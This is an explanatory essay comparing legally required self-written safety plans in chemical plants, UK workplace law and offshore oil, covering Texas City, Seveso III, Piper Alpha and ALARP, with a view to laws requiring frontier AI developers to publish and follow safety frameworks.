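# Legally required self-written safety plans in other industries, and what they show for AI

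## What it means to make a firm write and follow its own safety plan

Most safety law tells firms which precautions to take or what result to reach. Some laws instead require a firm to study its own hazards, write a plan to control them and, often, follow that plan. Governments have used this approach for mines, railways, chemical plants and meat processors, and recently for the developers of the most capable AI systems.

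Some rules for storing ammonia, a toxic gas that plants keep under pressure, are prescriptive, meaning that they fix the means a firm must use. The California Department of Industrial Relations, in *Safety Relief Valves*, requires every vessel in ammonia service to have at least one relief valve, a device that lets vapour out before the pressure bursts the vessel. The valve must be spring-loaded and must discharge upward into the open air, away from the vessel, under a loose-fitting rain cap. The Illinois Department of Agriculture, in *Safety Devices*, sets a numerical limit, requiring relief valves to start opening at no more than 110 percent of the container's design pressure. This rule is also prescriptive, because the limit is an instruction about the valve.

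A performance standard would set a measurable limit on how much ammonia may escape, or how much of it workers may breathe, and let the plant choose how to meet it, such as with better valves, smaller tanks or fewer joints.

The US federal standard *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR) requires a plant that holds more than a threshold quantity of a covered chemical to put together a team to work out what could go wrong. The team must include at least one employee who knows the process, and it must consider earlier incidents, human error and what happens if the safeguards fail. The employer must then resolve the team's recommendations, record how it did so, and have a team revisit the analysis at least every five years. It must also "develop and implement" written operating procedures. These duties do not specify which valve to fit or how much vapour may escape.

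Cary Coglianese and David Lazer call this third type management-based regulation. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), they distinguish the types by the stage of a firm's work that each regulates. Prescriptive rules, which they call "technology-based", govern what the firm does, performance standards govern its outputs, and management-based rules govern how it plans. The resulting document has many names, including hazard analysis, safety policy and risk management plan. Here, "self-written plan" covers all of them.

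Real regimes mix the types. For example, the federal chemical standard also requires the employer to document that its equipment complies with recognised good engineering practice and to include the exposure limits for each chemical in the plant's file.

Companies and trade associations impose similar requirements. Ford has required its suppliers to have their environmental management systems certified, and the American Chemistry Council requires outside verification of a management system as a condition of membership. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash classify these as private mandates and reserve the word "regulation" for government requirements.

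### When a state has reason to choose it

Coglianese and Lazer use cost to explain why a state might leave safety planning to the firm it is trying to control. They assume that a firm can usually find out how to make its own process safer more cheaply than a government can, but lacks enough motive to pay for the search or to share what it learns. The choice of rule then depends on whether the state can put the firm's knowledge to public use for less than it would spend acquiring that knowledge itself.

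The best type of regulation depends largely on how much it costs the state to measure the result it cares about, and on how alike firms are, both to one another and from year to year. If officials can monitor emissions cheaply, a performance standard is workable and lets each firm look for the least expensive way to comply. If most plants run similar equipment and the technology is stable, officials can study it once and write a prescriptive rule that fits nearly everyone. Where results are hard to measure and firms differ widely, neither performance standards nor prescriptive rules work well, and Coglianese and Lazer find a strong theoretical case for management-based regulation, other things being equal.

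Chemical accidents fit the description. No laboratory test can show whether a plant handles a chemical safely, and serious accidents are rare, so a plant with a clean record may be safe or just lucky. The federal standard covered more than 25,000 facilities, from petroleum firms to public wastewater works, when Coglianese and Lazer wrote. No agency could know that many processes in as much detail as their operators do.

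Proponents of this approach acknowledge that if officials cannot measure safety, and do not know a plant well enough to prescribe its equipment, they may also struggle to tell a good plan from a merely plausible one. What counts as "good management" is open-ended and differs from case to case. More detailed criteria make inspectors' judgments less arbitrary, but very specific ones take away the flexibility that justified the approach. Coglianese and Lazer therefore make the modest recommendation that governments use management-based rules at least where the alternatives are not feasible.

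### Writing a plan and having to follow it

A law can require a firm to write a plan without requiring the firm to carry it out. The standard example is Massachusetts's Toxics Use Reduction Act, which requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to trace those chemicals through their facilities and write plans for using less of them. A state-authorised planner must certify each plan, but the firm does not have to follow it. The public cannot read the plans because the law treats them as proprietary.

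Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *When Management-Based Regulation Goes Global*, explains the thinking. The law rests on faith that planning itself focuses managers' attention and gets them to solve problems. If the state enforced the plans, it would punish firms for setting ambitious goals, and firms would presumably learn to set easy ones. (He also reports that quite a few managers came to treat the planning as largely a paperwork exercise.)

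Scholars have sometimes called the whole approach "enforced self-regulation", a phrase that Coglianese and Lazer trace to John Braithwaite's 1982 work. Coglianese objects that the label makes sense only where a government requires firms to follow their own plans. Under such a requirement, called an adherence duty, a firm violates the law if it violates its plan. The federal chemical standard creates this duty for operating procedures with the words "and implement".

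Whether the law needs to impose this duty depends on what the firm would do without it. Coglianese and Lazer model the firm's choice in two stages. The firm first decides whether to plan, knowing the cost of planning, *C*, but having only an estimate, E(*M*), of the payoff from carrying out the plan, *M*. After planning, it knows *M* and decides whether to act. The state can set one expected penalty for failing to plan and another for failing to act on the plan. Without penalties, the firm plans if E(*M*) is greater than *C* and acts if *M* is greater than zero, which gives four cases depending on whether each condition holds.

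| Would the firm plan unprompted? | Would it then act unprompted? | What the state must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing; a voluntary scheme will do |
| No | Yes | Planning only |
| Yes | No | Action on the plan |
| No | No | Both |

Massachusetts wrote its law for the case in the second row of the table. The theory was that firms would save money by using fewer toxic chemicals but had never looked into it, so pushing them to look would be enough.

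An adherence duty alone, as in the third row, discourages the planning it depends on. Suppose a firm sees a 10 percent chance that planning will turn up a change worth $1 million to it, and otherwise expects nothing. E(*M*) is $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that planning will turn up a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would then force the firm to spend $2 million on it. E(*M*) becomes $100,000 minus $200,000, or -$100,000, so the firm does better not to plan. The adherence duty therefore has to come with a duty to plan, and with enough openness about the planning for the regulator to see what the firm found.

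Coglianese and Lazer think the fourth row is probably the most common, and it is the most demanding for the regulator. The firm will write the plan that costs it least if officials can check only whether it follows the plan, and will leave the expensive parts undone if they can check only the planning. Even if they can check both, the firm has little reason to record a hazard that inspectors would never have spotted, particularly if it is expensive to fix.

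Coglianese's worry about punishing ambition still applies when the stakes rise. It seems weakest where a firm would save money by following its plan anyway, and strongest where an accident would mostly harm other people. But firms are also least likely to follow their plans voluntarily in the latter cases, so a legal duty to do so is most needed there.

### The Robens report

Britain reached a similar idea in a different way. Parliament had legislated on factory conditions since 1802, usually one hazard at a time and often after a disaster. *Accidents and Apathy* (Sirrs, 2015) gives the late example of a 1969 Act on colliery tips, which Parliament passed after a spoil tip slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan in 1966 and killed 144 people. An earlier fire that killed eight people at a mill in Keighley had shaped the fire provisions of the Factories Act 1959.

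By 1970 this habit had produced nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules. The government appointed a committee to review them under Lord Robens, who had chaired the nationalised coal industry. Its report, *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), found regulations still in force for felt hat making (1902) and for a lead process that nobody used any more. About five million people worked in places that no safety statute covered, including schools and hospitals. About 1,000 people a year were dying at work. The death rate in factories had fallen from 17.5 per 100,000 workers in the first decade of the century to 4.5 in the 1960s, but the committee could find no clear trend in the annual number of deaths during the 1960s, and it suspected that the old method had stopped producing improvements.

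Its most telling evidence came from building sites. In 1966 factory inspectors watched 140 sites for six months and counted 270 reportable accidents. They could trace only 50, or 19 percent, to a clear breach of regulations. They did not think more regulations would have helped, because most of the accidents came from working habits, untidy sites and human error. This is decent evidence that detailed rules about physical safeguards fail to prevent many everyday injuries. It is less relevant to rare catastrophes, and it does not show that a written plan would have prevented the accidents that the rules did not.

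The committee concluded that there was too much law and that it made people apathetic, because they came to see safety as the inspector's job. "We need a more effectively self-regulating system," it wrote. Among other things, it proposed requiring every employer of about ten or more people to write down its safety policy and rules, and how it was organised to carry them out, and to show the statement to employees and visiting inspectors. The committee did not want the law to prescribe the form or contents in detail. The proposal also included no legal duty to follow the statement, but the committee hoped that writing it would be "a salutary exercise" for employers who had never tried. Parliament based the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 on the report's general argument, and British employers must now also assess their risks in writing.

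Critics attacked the reasoning early. Sirrs quotes Patrick Kinnersly, who in 1973 called the idea that employers and workers share an interest in safety "a dangerous myth". Others read the talk of apathy as a way of blaming the injured, although Sirrs points out that the committee held managers at least as responsible as workers. A later objection, from Steve Tombs and David Whyte, has held up better. They argue that this kind of self-regulation relies on every party doing its part and collapses if, for instance, budget cuts leave the inspectorate unable to enforce the law. Coglianese and Lazer's model supports this objection, since in all but the first of their four cases the firm acts only if it expects a penalty.

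### Six questions to ask of any such law

A frontier AI framework is a published document in which a developer describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Some laws from 2025 and 2026 require developers to publish a framework and follow it. These laws are management-based regulation with an adherence duty, so other industries' experience with this kind of regulation is relevant to them.

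That record is uneven, partly because two laws can both require a "safety plan" and have little else in common. Six questions separate them.

1. What must the plan contain? Massachusetts asks in general terms for an evaluation of ways to use fewer toxic chemicals. The eCFR text for chemical plants lists the operating phases that written procedures must cover, from first startup to emergency shutdown.

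2. Does anyone accept it? Acceptance is a regulator's formal decision on a plan, without which the activity may not start or go on. Canada required it of fish processors when Coglianese and Lazer wrote and the United States did not, a difference they put down largely to the American agency's thinner resources.

3. Is breaking it an offence? A firm may face a penalty for having no plan, for having a poor one, or for departing from a good one, and a given law may cover only some of these.

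4. Who checks practice? Inspectors may read the documents, watch the work, or do both. Some laws rely on a third-party audit, a check by someone who is neither the firm nor the regulator. Where the firm chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has some reason to go easy on its client.

5. Must the firm correct the faults it knows about? A hazard study produces a list of problems, and a firm can have an admirable study and a growing list. The federal chemical standard calls for a written schedule of repairs and for their completion "as soon as possible", which leaves room for argument about what is possible.

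6. What is the sanction? A penalty deters in proportion to its size and to the chance that anyone will impose it, so a large fine that no inspector is in a position to trigger does little. The Robens committee found British safety prosecutions slow and laborious. In the rare cases that did call for real punishment, it thought the available penalties far too small to make an impression, particularly on the larger firms.

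## Plans kept on site and plans sent to the authority: chemical plants in the United States and Europe

The operator of a factory that stores 250 tonnes of ammonia in Texas or Belgium must study how the ammonia could escape. In Texas, the operator keeps the study in its own files, and the federal workplace-safety agency sees it only if an inspector asks for it. In Belgium, the operator must send a safety report to the authorities, who must examine it and tell the operator their conclusions.

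The chemistry is the same in Europe and the United States, so comparing them comes fairly close to isolating the effect of whether the government sees a plant's safety plan before an accident. The comparison is imperfect because the two also differ in how often inspectors visit, what inspectors can order and how they count accidents.

### The American standard

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, according to *Management-Based Regulation*, though later estimates are much higher. American regulators then began looking for new ways to prevent chemical accidents. In 1990 Congress ordered the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to write rules for dangerous chemicals, and OSHA issued its process safety management standard in 1992. For ammonia, the standard applies to quantities of 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more.

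Besides the hazard analysis and written procedures, the standard's fourteen elements include training, contractor supervision, equipment maintenance, emergency planning and a safety review before new equipment starts up. Under "management of change", the employer must consider the risks of a modification before making it. The employer must also investigate near misses, events that could have caused a catastrophic release but did not.

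Most of this depends on the five-yearly hazard analysis. A common method is the hazard and operability study, in which the team takes one section of the plant at a time and combines a guide word, such as "more", "less" or "no", with a property such as flow, level or pressure. Each combination describes a deviation from how the process should run, and the team asks what could cause it, what it would lead to and what safeguards are already in place. Here is an invented entry for an ammonia delivery:

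| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Section of plant | Storage vessel, during filling from a road tanker |
| Deviation | More level: liquid rises past the safe maximum |
| Cause | The level gauge sticks, and the operator keeps pumping |
| Consequence | The liquid has no room to expand; the relief valve opens and releases ammonia |
| Existing safeguards | Operator watches the gauge; high-level alarm driven by the same gauge; relief valve |
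| Recommendation | Fit a second, independent level sensor that stops the pump |
| Owner and date | Maintenance manager, 30 September |

The existing alarm will stay silent because it takes its reading from the same stuck gauge that leads the operator to keep pumping. A tired team can miss this, write "high-level alarm" in the safeguards column and judge the protection adequate, and its file will look just as complete as one from a good team that noticed the problem.

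Closing the recommendation takes several more steps. An engineer has to choose the sensor and check that the change creates no new hazard. Maintenance staff install and test it. A supervisor rewrites the filling procedure, trains the operators and adds the sensor to the list of equipment that needs regular testing. A manager should sign off the recommendation only after all of this is done, but one under pressure can sign much earlier, for example when the work order goes out.

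OSHA's enforcement guidance also allows the employer to decline the recommendation for a good reason recorded in writing: the team got a fact wrong, the measure is unnecessary for safety or infeasible, or another measure would protect people equally well.

The employer must audit its own compliance at least every three years and certify that it has done so. It can use its own staff, but at least one auditor must know the process. The employer must document its response to each finding and the correction of each deficiency. It must keep the two latest audit reports but does not have to send them to OSHA.

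### The plan that EPA receives

OSHA's standard protects workers. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a parallel program, the Risk Management Program, to protect people outside the plant. EPA adopted the main rule in 1996. A covered plant must file a risk management plan with the agency and update it at least every five years.

The plan includes a worst-case release scenario. For a toxic gas, this estimates how far a dangerous cloud would travel if the largest vessel emptied in ten minutes. The plan also gives the plant's five-year accident history and summarises its prevention measures and emergency arrangements. These duties overlap heavily with OSHA's, so the two agencies arranged for a single management system to satisfy both, as *Management-Based Regulation* describes.

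EPA does not approve the plan, but EPA and state inspectors may arrive unannounced and can check whether the plan meets the rule and whether the plant follows it. The filed document is a summary that shows where the ammonia is and how many people live within reach of a leak. The full hazard analysis stays at the plant, so an official reading the summary cannot see whether last year's recommendation for a second level sensor is still open.

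The public sees even less, because Congress restricted access to the worst-case scenarios in 1999 for fear that terrorists would use them. People who want to read the scenarios generally have to visit a federal reading room.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that made ingredients for petrol. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without drawing any out. A separate high-level alarm failed, and the level instrument, which covered only the bottom few feet of the tower, showed the level falling slowly while the liquid climbed towards the top.

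Liquid spilled into the pipework above, relief valves opened, and the overflow reached an old drum whose stack vented into the air. Fuel shot out of the stack and ignited. The explosion killed 15 contract workers, who were in or near temporary trailers close to the unit, and injured 180 other people.

The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, a small federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but issues no fines, published its findings in 2007. BP had carried out a hazard analysis of the unit and revalidated it twice, but the analyses did not properly examine what would happen if someone overfilled the tower. The startup procedure was out of date. Operators had overfilled the tower in most startups over the previous five years, and managers had not investigated these as near misses. The venting drum had also released dangerous vapour several times before.

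BP's own auditors had found many of these problems and told managers about them, so the managers cannot have been wholly surprised. A 2003 audit described the refinery's infrastructure as poor, found many overdue action items, and raised doubts about whether the site had the resources to meet its commitments. Early in 2005, consultants surveyed the workforce and reported that workers were unusually afraid of a catastrophe.

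At the Board's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, to examine its five American refineries. In 2007 the panel reported serious process-safety weaknesses at all five. BP's audits tended to check that a required system existed and paid less attention to how well it worked. The company sometimes failed to track known deficiencies through to correction, so auditors kept finding the same faults. BP had also taken its falling rate of personal injuries, such as slips and cuts, as a sign that the risk of explosions was under control.

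OSHA learned none of this in time to act on it. The agency had no right to receive the audits automatically, and the Board found that it had made no comprehensive process-safety inspection of any refinery in the ten years before the explosion.

In September 2005, OSHA fined BP about $21.4 million for some 300 violations, and BP agreed in a settlement to find and correct the hazards. When inspectors returned in 2009, they concluded that BP had left much of the work undone. OSHA proposed a further $87.4 million in penalties. Of this, $56.7 million was for 270 failures to correct hazards, at $210,000 each, or thirty days at the legal maximum of $7,000 a day. The other $30.7 million was for 439 new wilful violations at $70,000 each. BP contested the penalties and eventually paid $50.6 million for the failures to correct hazards and about $13 million for most of the new violations.

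The company also pleaded guilty to a felony under the accident-prevention part of the Clean Air Act and paid a $50 million criminal fine. These sums were very large by OSHA's standards but small for a company that typically earned more than $10 billion a year.

In the second round, OSHA could charge BP with a failure to correct because the settlement had given the agency a list of BP's promises with dates. Before 2005, BP had a similar list in its own audit files, but no official had a copy. This seems a fairly strong argument for giving the regulator the list of open repairs. It is a weaker argument for giving the regulator the hazard analysis, because BP's analysis of the tower contained little about overfilling.

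### Richmond and California's refinery rule

Chevron's refinery in Richmond, on San Francisco Bay, complicates the argument that filing the plan would have prevented the Texas City accident. The refinery was subject to a local safety ordinance as well as the federal rules. The ordinance required Chevron to submit a safety plan to Contra Costa County, whose engineers reviewed it and audited the refinery.

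On 6 August 2012 a corroded pipe in the refinery's crude oil unit ruptured. A cloud of flammable vapour surrounded nineteen workers, all of whom survived. The fire sent smoke over the surrounding towns, and about 15,000 people sought medical treatment.

The Chemical Safety Board found that Chevron's own specialists understood this type of corrosion well. In 2009 they had recommended inspecting every component of the pipes most at risk, because one thin section can fail while the sections next to it look sound. The refinery did not do this for the pipe that burst. The unit's hazard analysis mentioned corrosion but relied on general safeguards, such as the inspection programme, without establishing that they worked. County officials could read a plan that looked reasonable and not learn that a recommendation had stalled inside the company.

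The Board concluded that the law itself was at fault. American rules required refineries to carry out activities such as an analysis and an audit, but not to reduce risk to any particular level, and they gave regulators no duty to judge the result. In a 2013 draft report, the Board's staff urged California to adopt the safety case, a structured argument that a plant is safe enough, which a regulator must accept before the plant can operate. The main record of how this works comes from offshore oil. In January 2014, two of the Board's three members voted to postpone the report, partly because they doubted that a foreign system could be transferred and wanted to look more closely at improving the existing one. The Board issued the report later that year.

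California's refinery rule, in force since October 2017, still has employers write their own safety plans and does not require the state to accept them, but it limits employers' discretion in several ways.

- Specialists must review how each process could corrode or otherwise damage its equipment, which addresses the cause of the Richmond fire directly.
- When a team proposes ways to control a hazard, it must consider removing the hazard before it considers alarms and procedures.
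- The refinery must assess its own safety culture and let workers take part in the analyses.
- Most corrective actions from a hazard analysis have a deadline of about two and a half years, where the federal standard says "as soon as possible". Work that needs a shutdown can wait for one.

A separate California law of 2014 requires refineries to tell the state each year when they plan to shut units down for maintenance, and lets officials see the related corrosion and repair records beforehand. This comes close to giving officials what OSHA lacked at Texas City, which was advance knowledge of the work a refinery intends to do and the work it intends to put off. Accident counts cannot show whether the package has prevented a disaster, because California has fewer than twenty refineries and disasters are rare.

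### The Seveso Directive

The European law on chemical accidents is named after Seveso, a town near Milan where a chemical plant released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic compound, in July 1976. The first Seveso Directive, from 1982, required operators of the most dangerous plants to notify the authorities of their substances, processes and possible accidents. (A directive binds the member states, which write their own national laws to carry it out.) A second version in 1996 added requirements on management systems, inspection and the use of land near plants. The third, Seveso III, dates from 2012 and has applied since June 2015.

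Seveso III sorts sites into two tiers by the quantity of dangerous substances they hold. For ammonia, the lower tier starts at 50 tonnes and the upper tier at 200, so the factory with 250 tonnes is an upper-tier site. Operators in both tiers must tell the authority what they hold and write a major-accident prevention policy. The policy sets out the operator's aims, the responsibilities of its managers and its commitment to keep improving. Whether the operator must also send the policy to the authority depends on national law.

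An upper-tier operator must also write a safety report and send it to the authority. In it, the operator must demonstrate that it has identified the possible major accidents and taken the necessary measures to prevent them, and that the plant's design and maintenance are reliable enough. It must also show that it has put into effect its safety management system, the standing roles and procedures it uses to control risk. The operator must review the report at least every five years, and sooner after a major accident or when new knowledge justifies it.

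The authority must examine the report and communicate its conclusions within a reasonable time. It must inspect upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years, unless it has drawn up an inspection programme based on a systematic appraisal of the risks at each site. If it finds an important breach, it must inspect again within six months. If an operator's measures are "seriously deficient", the state must prohibit operation. OSHA, by contrast, generally has to ask a court to stop work that poses an imminent danger.

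| | OSHA standard | EPA programme | Seveso III, upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the plan? | Nobody; it stays on site | EPA | The national authority |
| Must an official judge it? | No | No | Yes |
| Fixed inspection interval? | No | No | One year, unless a risk-based programme sets another |
| What can the public read? | Nothing by right | Most of the filed summary, with limits on the worst cases | Basic information online; the safety report on request, minus confidential parts |

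Seveso III also puts a heavier burden of proof on the operator, which must be able to show the authority at any time that it has taken all necessary measures. The European authority therefore has, at least in law, nearly everything that OSHA lacked before Texas City.

### Whether the safety report contained the accident

A safety report can prepare a plant and its neighbours only for the accidents its writers think of. Investigators of several European disasters have compared the safety reports with what happened and found shortcomings in the reports.

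The AZF fertiliser factory in Toulouse, France, was an upper-tier site. On 21 September 2001 a warehouse there exploded, killing about 30 people and injuring thousands across the city. The warehouse held several hundred tonnes of rejected and off-specification ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser ingredient that can detonate. The factory's hazard studies had concentrated on other dangers, including toxic gas leaks, and had not examined an explosion in that warehouse. Specialists at the time generally thought that stored ammonium nitrate was very unlikely to detonate.

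The omission also affected people outside the factory, because French authorities used the accident scenarios in these studies to decide how close to a plant people could build. In 2003, a French law created risk-prevention plans for the land around upper-tier sites, and the EU amended the directive to set low thresholds for off-specification ammonium nitrate.

The safety report for Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, came closer to describing the accident that happened there. Early on 11 December 2005, a tank overflowed during filling and released more than 250,000 litres of petrol. The vapour exploded, injuring 43 people and starting a fire that burned for days. Nobody died, largely because the neighbouring offices were almost empty on a Sunday morning.

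The depot's safety planning treated a large pool of burning fuel as the worst credible outcome and did not account for an explosion of such force. The British authorities had made the same assumption in their advice on building near fuel depots. Officials reviewing a plan will not catch a mistaken assumption they share with its writer, and in this case the whole industry shared it.

The overflow had a much more ordinary cause, close to the invented ammonia example. The level gauge stuck, as it had 14 times in the preceding three and a half months, and the independent switch that should have stopped the filling did not work. A working gauge and switch would have prevented the overflow without a better scenario. British regulators later concluded that the depot's systems for filling tanks were deficient, that staff did not follow them properly, and that independent auditors had nonetheless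 reviewed them. The courts imposed fines and costs of about £9.5 million on five companies.

Lubrizol makes additives for lubricants at an upper-tier plant in Rouen, in northern France. On 26 September 2019 a fire spread across its storage areas and those of a neighbouring warehouse company, burning about 9,500 tonnes of products and sending a plume of black smoke about 22 kilometres long over the region. No one died. Lubrizol had included a warehouse fire in its safety report and rated it very unlikely. The actual fire was larger than the one it had described, and much of the burned material was on the neighbouring company's site, which did not have Seveso status.

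People in Rouen wanted to know what they were breathing, but the safety report was a poor source for that information. The state already had Lubrizol's plan, but on the morning of the fire it needed a current list of the contents of two warehouses. The authorities published a list of the burned products five days after the fire. France then tightened its rules so that operators must keep up-to-date inventories in a form the public can understand and must consider in their safety reports which toxic substances a fire would produce.

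Sending safety reports to the authority therefore did less in these cases than its supporters might hope. It failed most clearly at Toulouse, where the report omitted the accident scenario, and at Buncefield it could not alert the authority to a gauge that kept sticking. But disasters are a biased sample. If an authority objects to a safety report and gets the operator to fit a second sensor that prevents an accident, nobody writes an inquiry report about it.

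Accident totals are hard to compare because the United States and the EU count different things. The European Commission's implementation reports give figures of about 12,000 Seveso sites and roughly 30 major accidents a year. EPA counted roughly 100 accidents a year between 2016 and 2020, at a similar number of American sites. EPA counts an accident that causes a single injury on site, whereas Seveso III generally requires a report to the Commission only after more serious harm, such as a death, six workers in hospital for at least a day or €2 million of damage on site. The gap might reflect better prevention in Europe, or it might come entirely from the different definitions.

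### EPA's rule and the Chemical Safety Board in late 2026

The United States has moved towards disclosure and back several times. According to the Office of Management and Budget's agenda of federal rules, EPA expanded the Risk Management Program in January 2017, repealed several major parts of the expansion in December 2019, and expanded the programme again in March 2024. The 2024 rule requires some plants to study safer technologies and requires plants to hire an outside auditor after certain accidents. Plants must also state in the filed plan which of certain safety recommendations they have declined, and why. That last requirement would have given EPA some of the information it now lacks. Plants had until May 2027 to comply with most of the new requirements.

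On 24 February 2026 EPA proposed amending the rule again in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). The proposal would change several provisions, including those on safer technology, third-party audits, employee participation, public information and the documentation of declined recommendations. In an August summary, *EPA proposes significant revisions to Risk Management Program regulations* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane counts 14 substantive issues and says the proposal would rescind several of the most significant amendments.

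EPA wants to bring the programme back into line with OSHA's standard and estimates that plants would save about $235 million to $242 million a year. It also wants to remove burdens where no specific data show that a requirement has reduced accidents or would do so. That test is hard for any rule about rare events to meet, because a plant may have avoided accidents by luck. But EPA is right that nobody has produced strong evidence for the individual provisions, and duplicated duties do cost money.

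The public comment period has closed. In August, Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year, but in late October the Office of Management and Budget still listed the rule at the proposed stage. The 2024 rule remains the law until EPA issues a final rule.

The Chemical Safety Board has called the proposal "a significant step backwards", according to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026). The Board has fewer than 50 employees, and its future is uncertain. It matters to a system that keeps plans on site because much of what outsiders know about the files at Texas City and Richmond comes from its investigations. Jordan Barab, a former senior OSHA official, told WTOP News that OSHA and EPA mainly look at whether a company broke a rule, while the Board can also investigate causes that no rule covers,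 such as fatigue or neglected maintenance.

For the second year in a row, the White House has proposed ending the Board's funding, on the ground that it duplicates other agencies' work. An initial House proposal would have cut the Board's budget from $14.4 million to about $8.2 million, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*. The House Appropriations Committee took up that proposal shortly after a tank failed on 26 May 2026 at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 people. The committee then approved $14 million for 2027, roughly the same as in 2026, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026).

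That vote did not settle the matter, because both chambers and the president must agree. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version of the bill for the Interior Department and environmental agencies on 12 November. Federal agencies are running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026 (Mondaq, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). In mid-November the law firm Steptoe, in its federal spending newsletter *The Topline* (2026), considered another short extension the most likely outcome. By 20 November it was describing the talks as deadlocked and a government shutdown as a growing possibility.

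## Acceptance before work or audit afterwards: offshore oil in Britain and the United States

Under Seveso III, an upper-tier plant can normally keep running unless officials find its measures seriously deficient. In Britain, by contrast, an operator may not start up an offshore oil platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case. American law requires offshore operators to run a management system that covers many of the same subjects, but no official accepts it, and the government relies largely on audits to learn how well it works. Comparing the two countries is an unusually good way to test the effect of acceptance because many of the same companies operate in both, though the waters, the rigs and the ways of counting accidents all differ.

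### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was a North Sea oil and gas platform that Occidental Petroleum operated. On 6 July 1988 maintenance workers removed a safety valve from a pump for condensate, a light, flammable liquid that comes up with natural gas, and covered the opening with a metal plate that did not seal tightly. That evening the other condensate pump stopped, and the night shift put the first pump back into service. Control room staff knew about the repair work on it but not about the missing valve, according to IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers. Condensate leaked out and exploded, and the fire burst the gas pipelines that connected Piper Alpha to other platforms. The disaster killed 167 people, many of them in the accommodation block, where nobody told them to escape however they could.

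Piper Alpha had a procedure for this situation, called a permit-to-work system. Supervisors were supposed to authorise each maintenance job in writing, record what equipment was out of service, and sign again when it was safe to use. In practice, signatures and gas-test results were often missing, and supervisors left permits on the control room desk at the end of a shift when they should have handed them over in person. Flight Safety Australia's *Fire and fury* reports that Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, told a conference in 2013 that the system was inadequate and that people had "habitually and frequently" departed from it. The system had also failed in an earlier accident, for which Occidental had paid a fine. The opposition's energy spokesman told Parliament in 1990 that a worker had died in that accident, in 1987 (Hansard).

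Government inspectors visited the platform in June 1987 and again in June 1988, the month before the explosion. Cullen found their visits "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety" (quoted in Oil & Gas Journal, 1990). Understaffing was part of the problem. The opposition said there were eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations, while the minister said the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980; the two figures were evidently counted differently. More fundamentally, Cullen doubted whether this kind of inspection could ever show how well an operator managed safety. An inspector who samples equipment can find a faulty pump but is less likely to notice that the night shift has stopped reading the permits.

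Occidental had also not systematically worked out what could go wrong. Cullen said, in remarks reported by Energy Voice, that managers had rejected as impractical both fireproofing for the structure and seabed valves that could have cut off the gas pipelines. They relied instead on emergency valves and a limited water-spray system, and the first explosion wrecked both.

Cullen's 1990 report made 106 recommendations, chiefly that every operator should submit a safety case to a single regulator within the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety agency. The government accepted the report's conclusions. Hansard's *Offshore installations* records that Cullen wanted each operator to demonstrate in its safety case that it had made adequate provision against pipeline hazards. Even after Piper Alpha, he did not recommend an immediate rule requiring seabed valves on every pipeline.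 Such a rule would have been easier to enforce, but it would have covered only the hazard that the disaster had just exposed.

### Building the safety case

Britain put the scheme into law with regulations in 1992 and issued new versions in 2005 and 2015. IMCA's *Revised UK Offshore Regulations*, a notice from the marine contractors' trade association, says the main principles are unchanged in the latest version.

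*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* require the operator to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, such as a fire, an explosion or a loss of control over a well. The operator must assess the likelihood and consequences of each accident, and show that it has taken or will take suitable measures to control the risks. It must also show that its management system is adequate and that it has arrangements for auditing it.

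How much the operator must spend on those measures depends on a standard used throughout British safety law, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Court of Appeal defined "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949. The operator weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* says this differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis because a company may have to adopt a measure that costs more than its calculated benefit.

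HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through an example from a chemical plant, and the method is the same offshore. An explosion at the plant would kill 20 people and injure 340. Analysts put its probability at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. The expected benefit of eliminating the risk of explosion is the total money value of preventing those deaths and injuries, multiplied by the annual probability and by the 25 years.

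| Harm | People | Value of preventing one case | Expected benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

An ordinary cost-benefit test would require the company to spend no more than £9,283. HSE multiplies this by a "disproportion factor", which it thinks is unlikely to exceed 10 in this case, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000. These figures use 2003 values. Goodfellow (2025), in *CBA to demonstrate ALARP*, puts the value of preventing a death at about £2 million today, which would raise the limit to roughly £140,000 if the injury values rose by the same proportion.

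The choice of factor depends partly on judgment. HSE has no formula for deciding when disproportion becomes gross, though its nuclear inspectors have started from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers and up to 10 for high risks to the public. A presentation to the pipeline operators' association (UKOPA, 2006) described factors above about 30 as rare.

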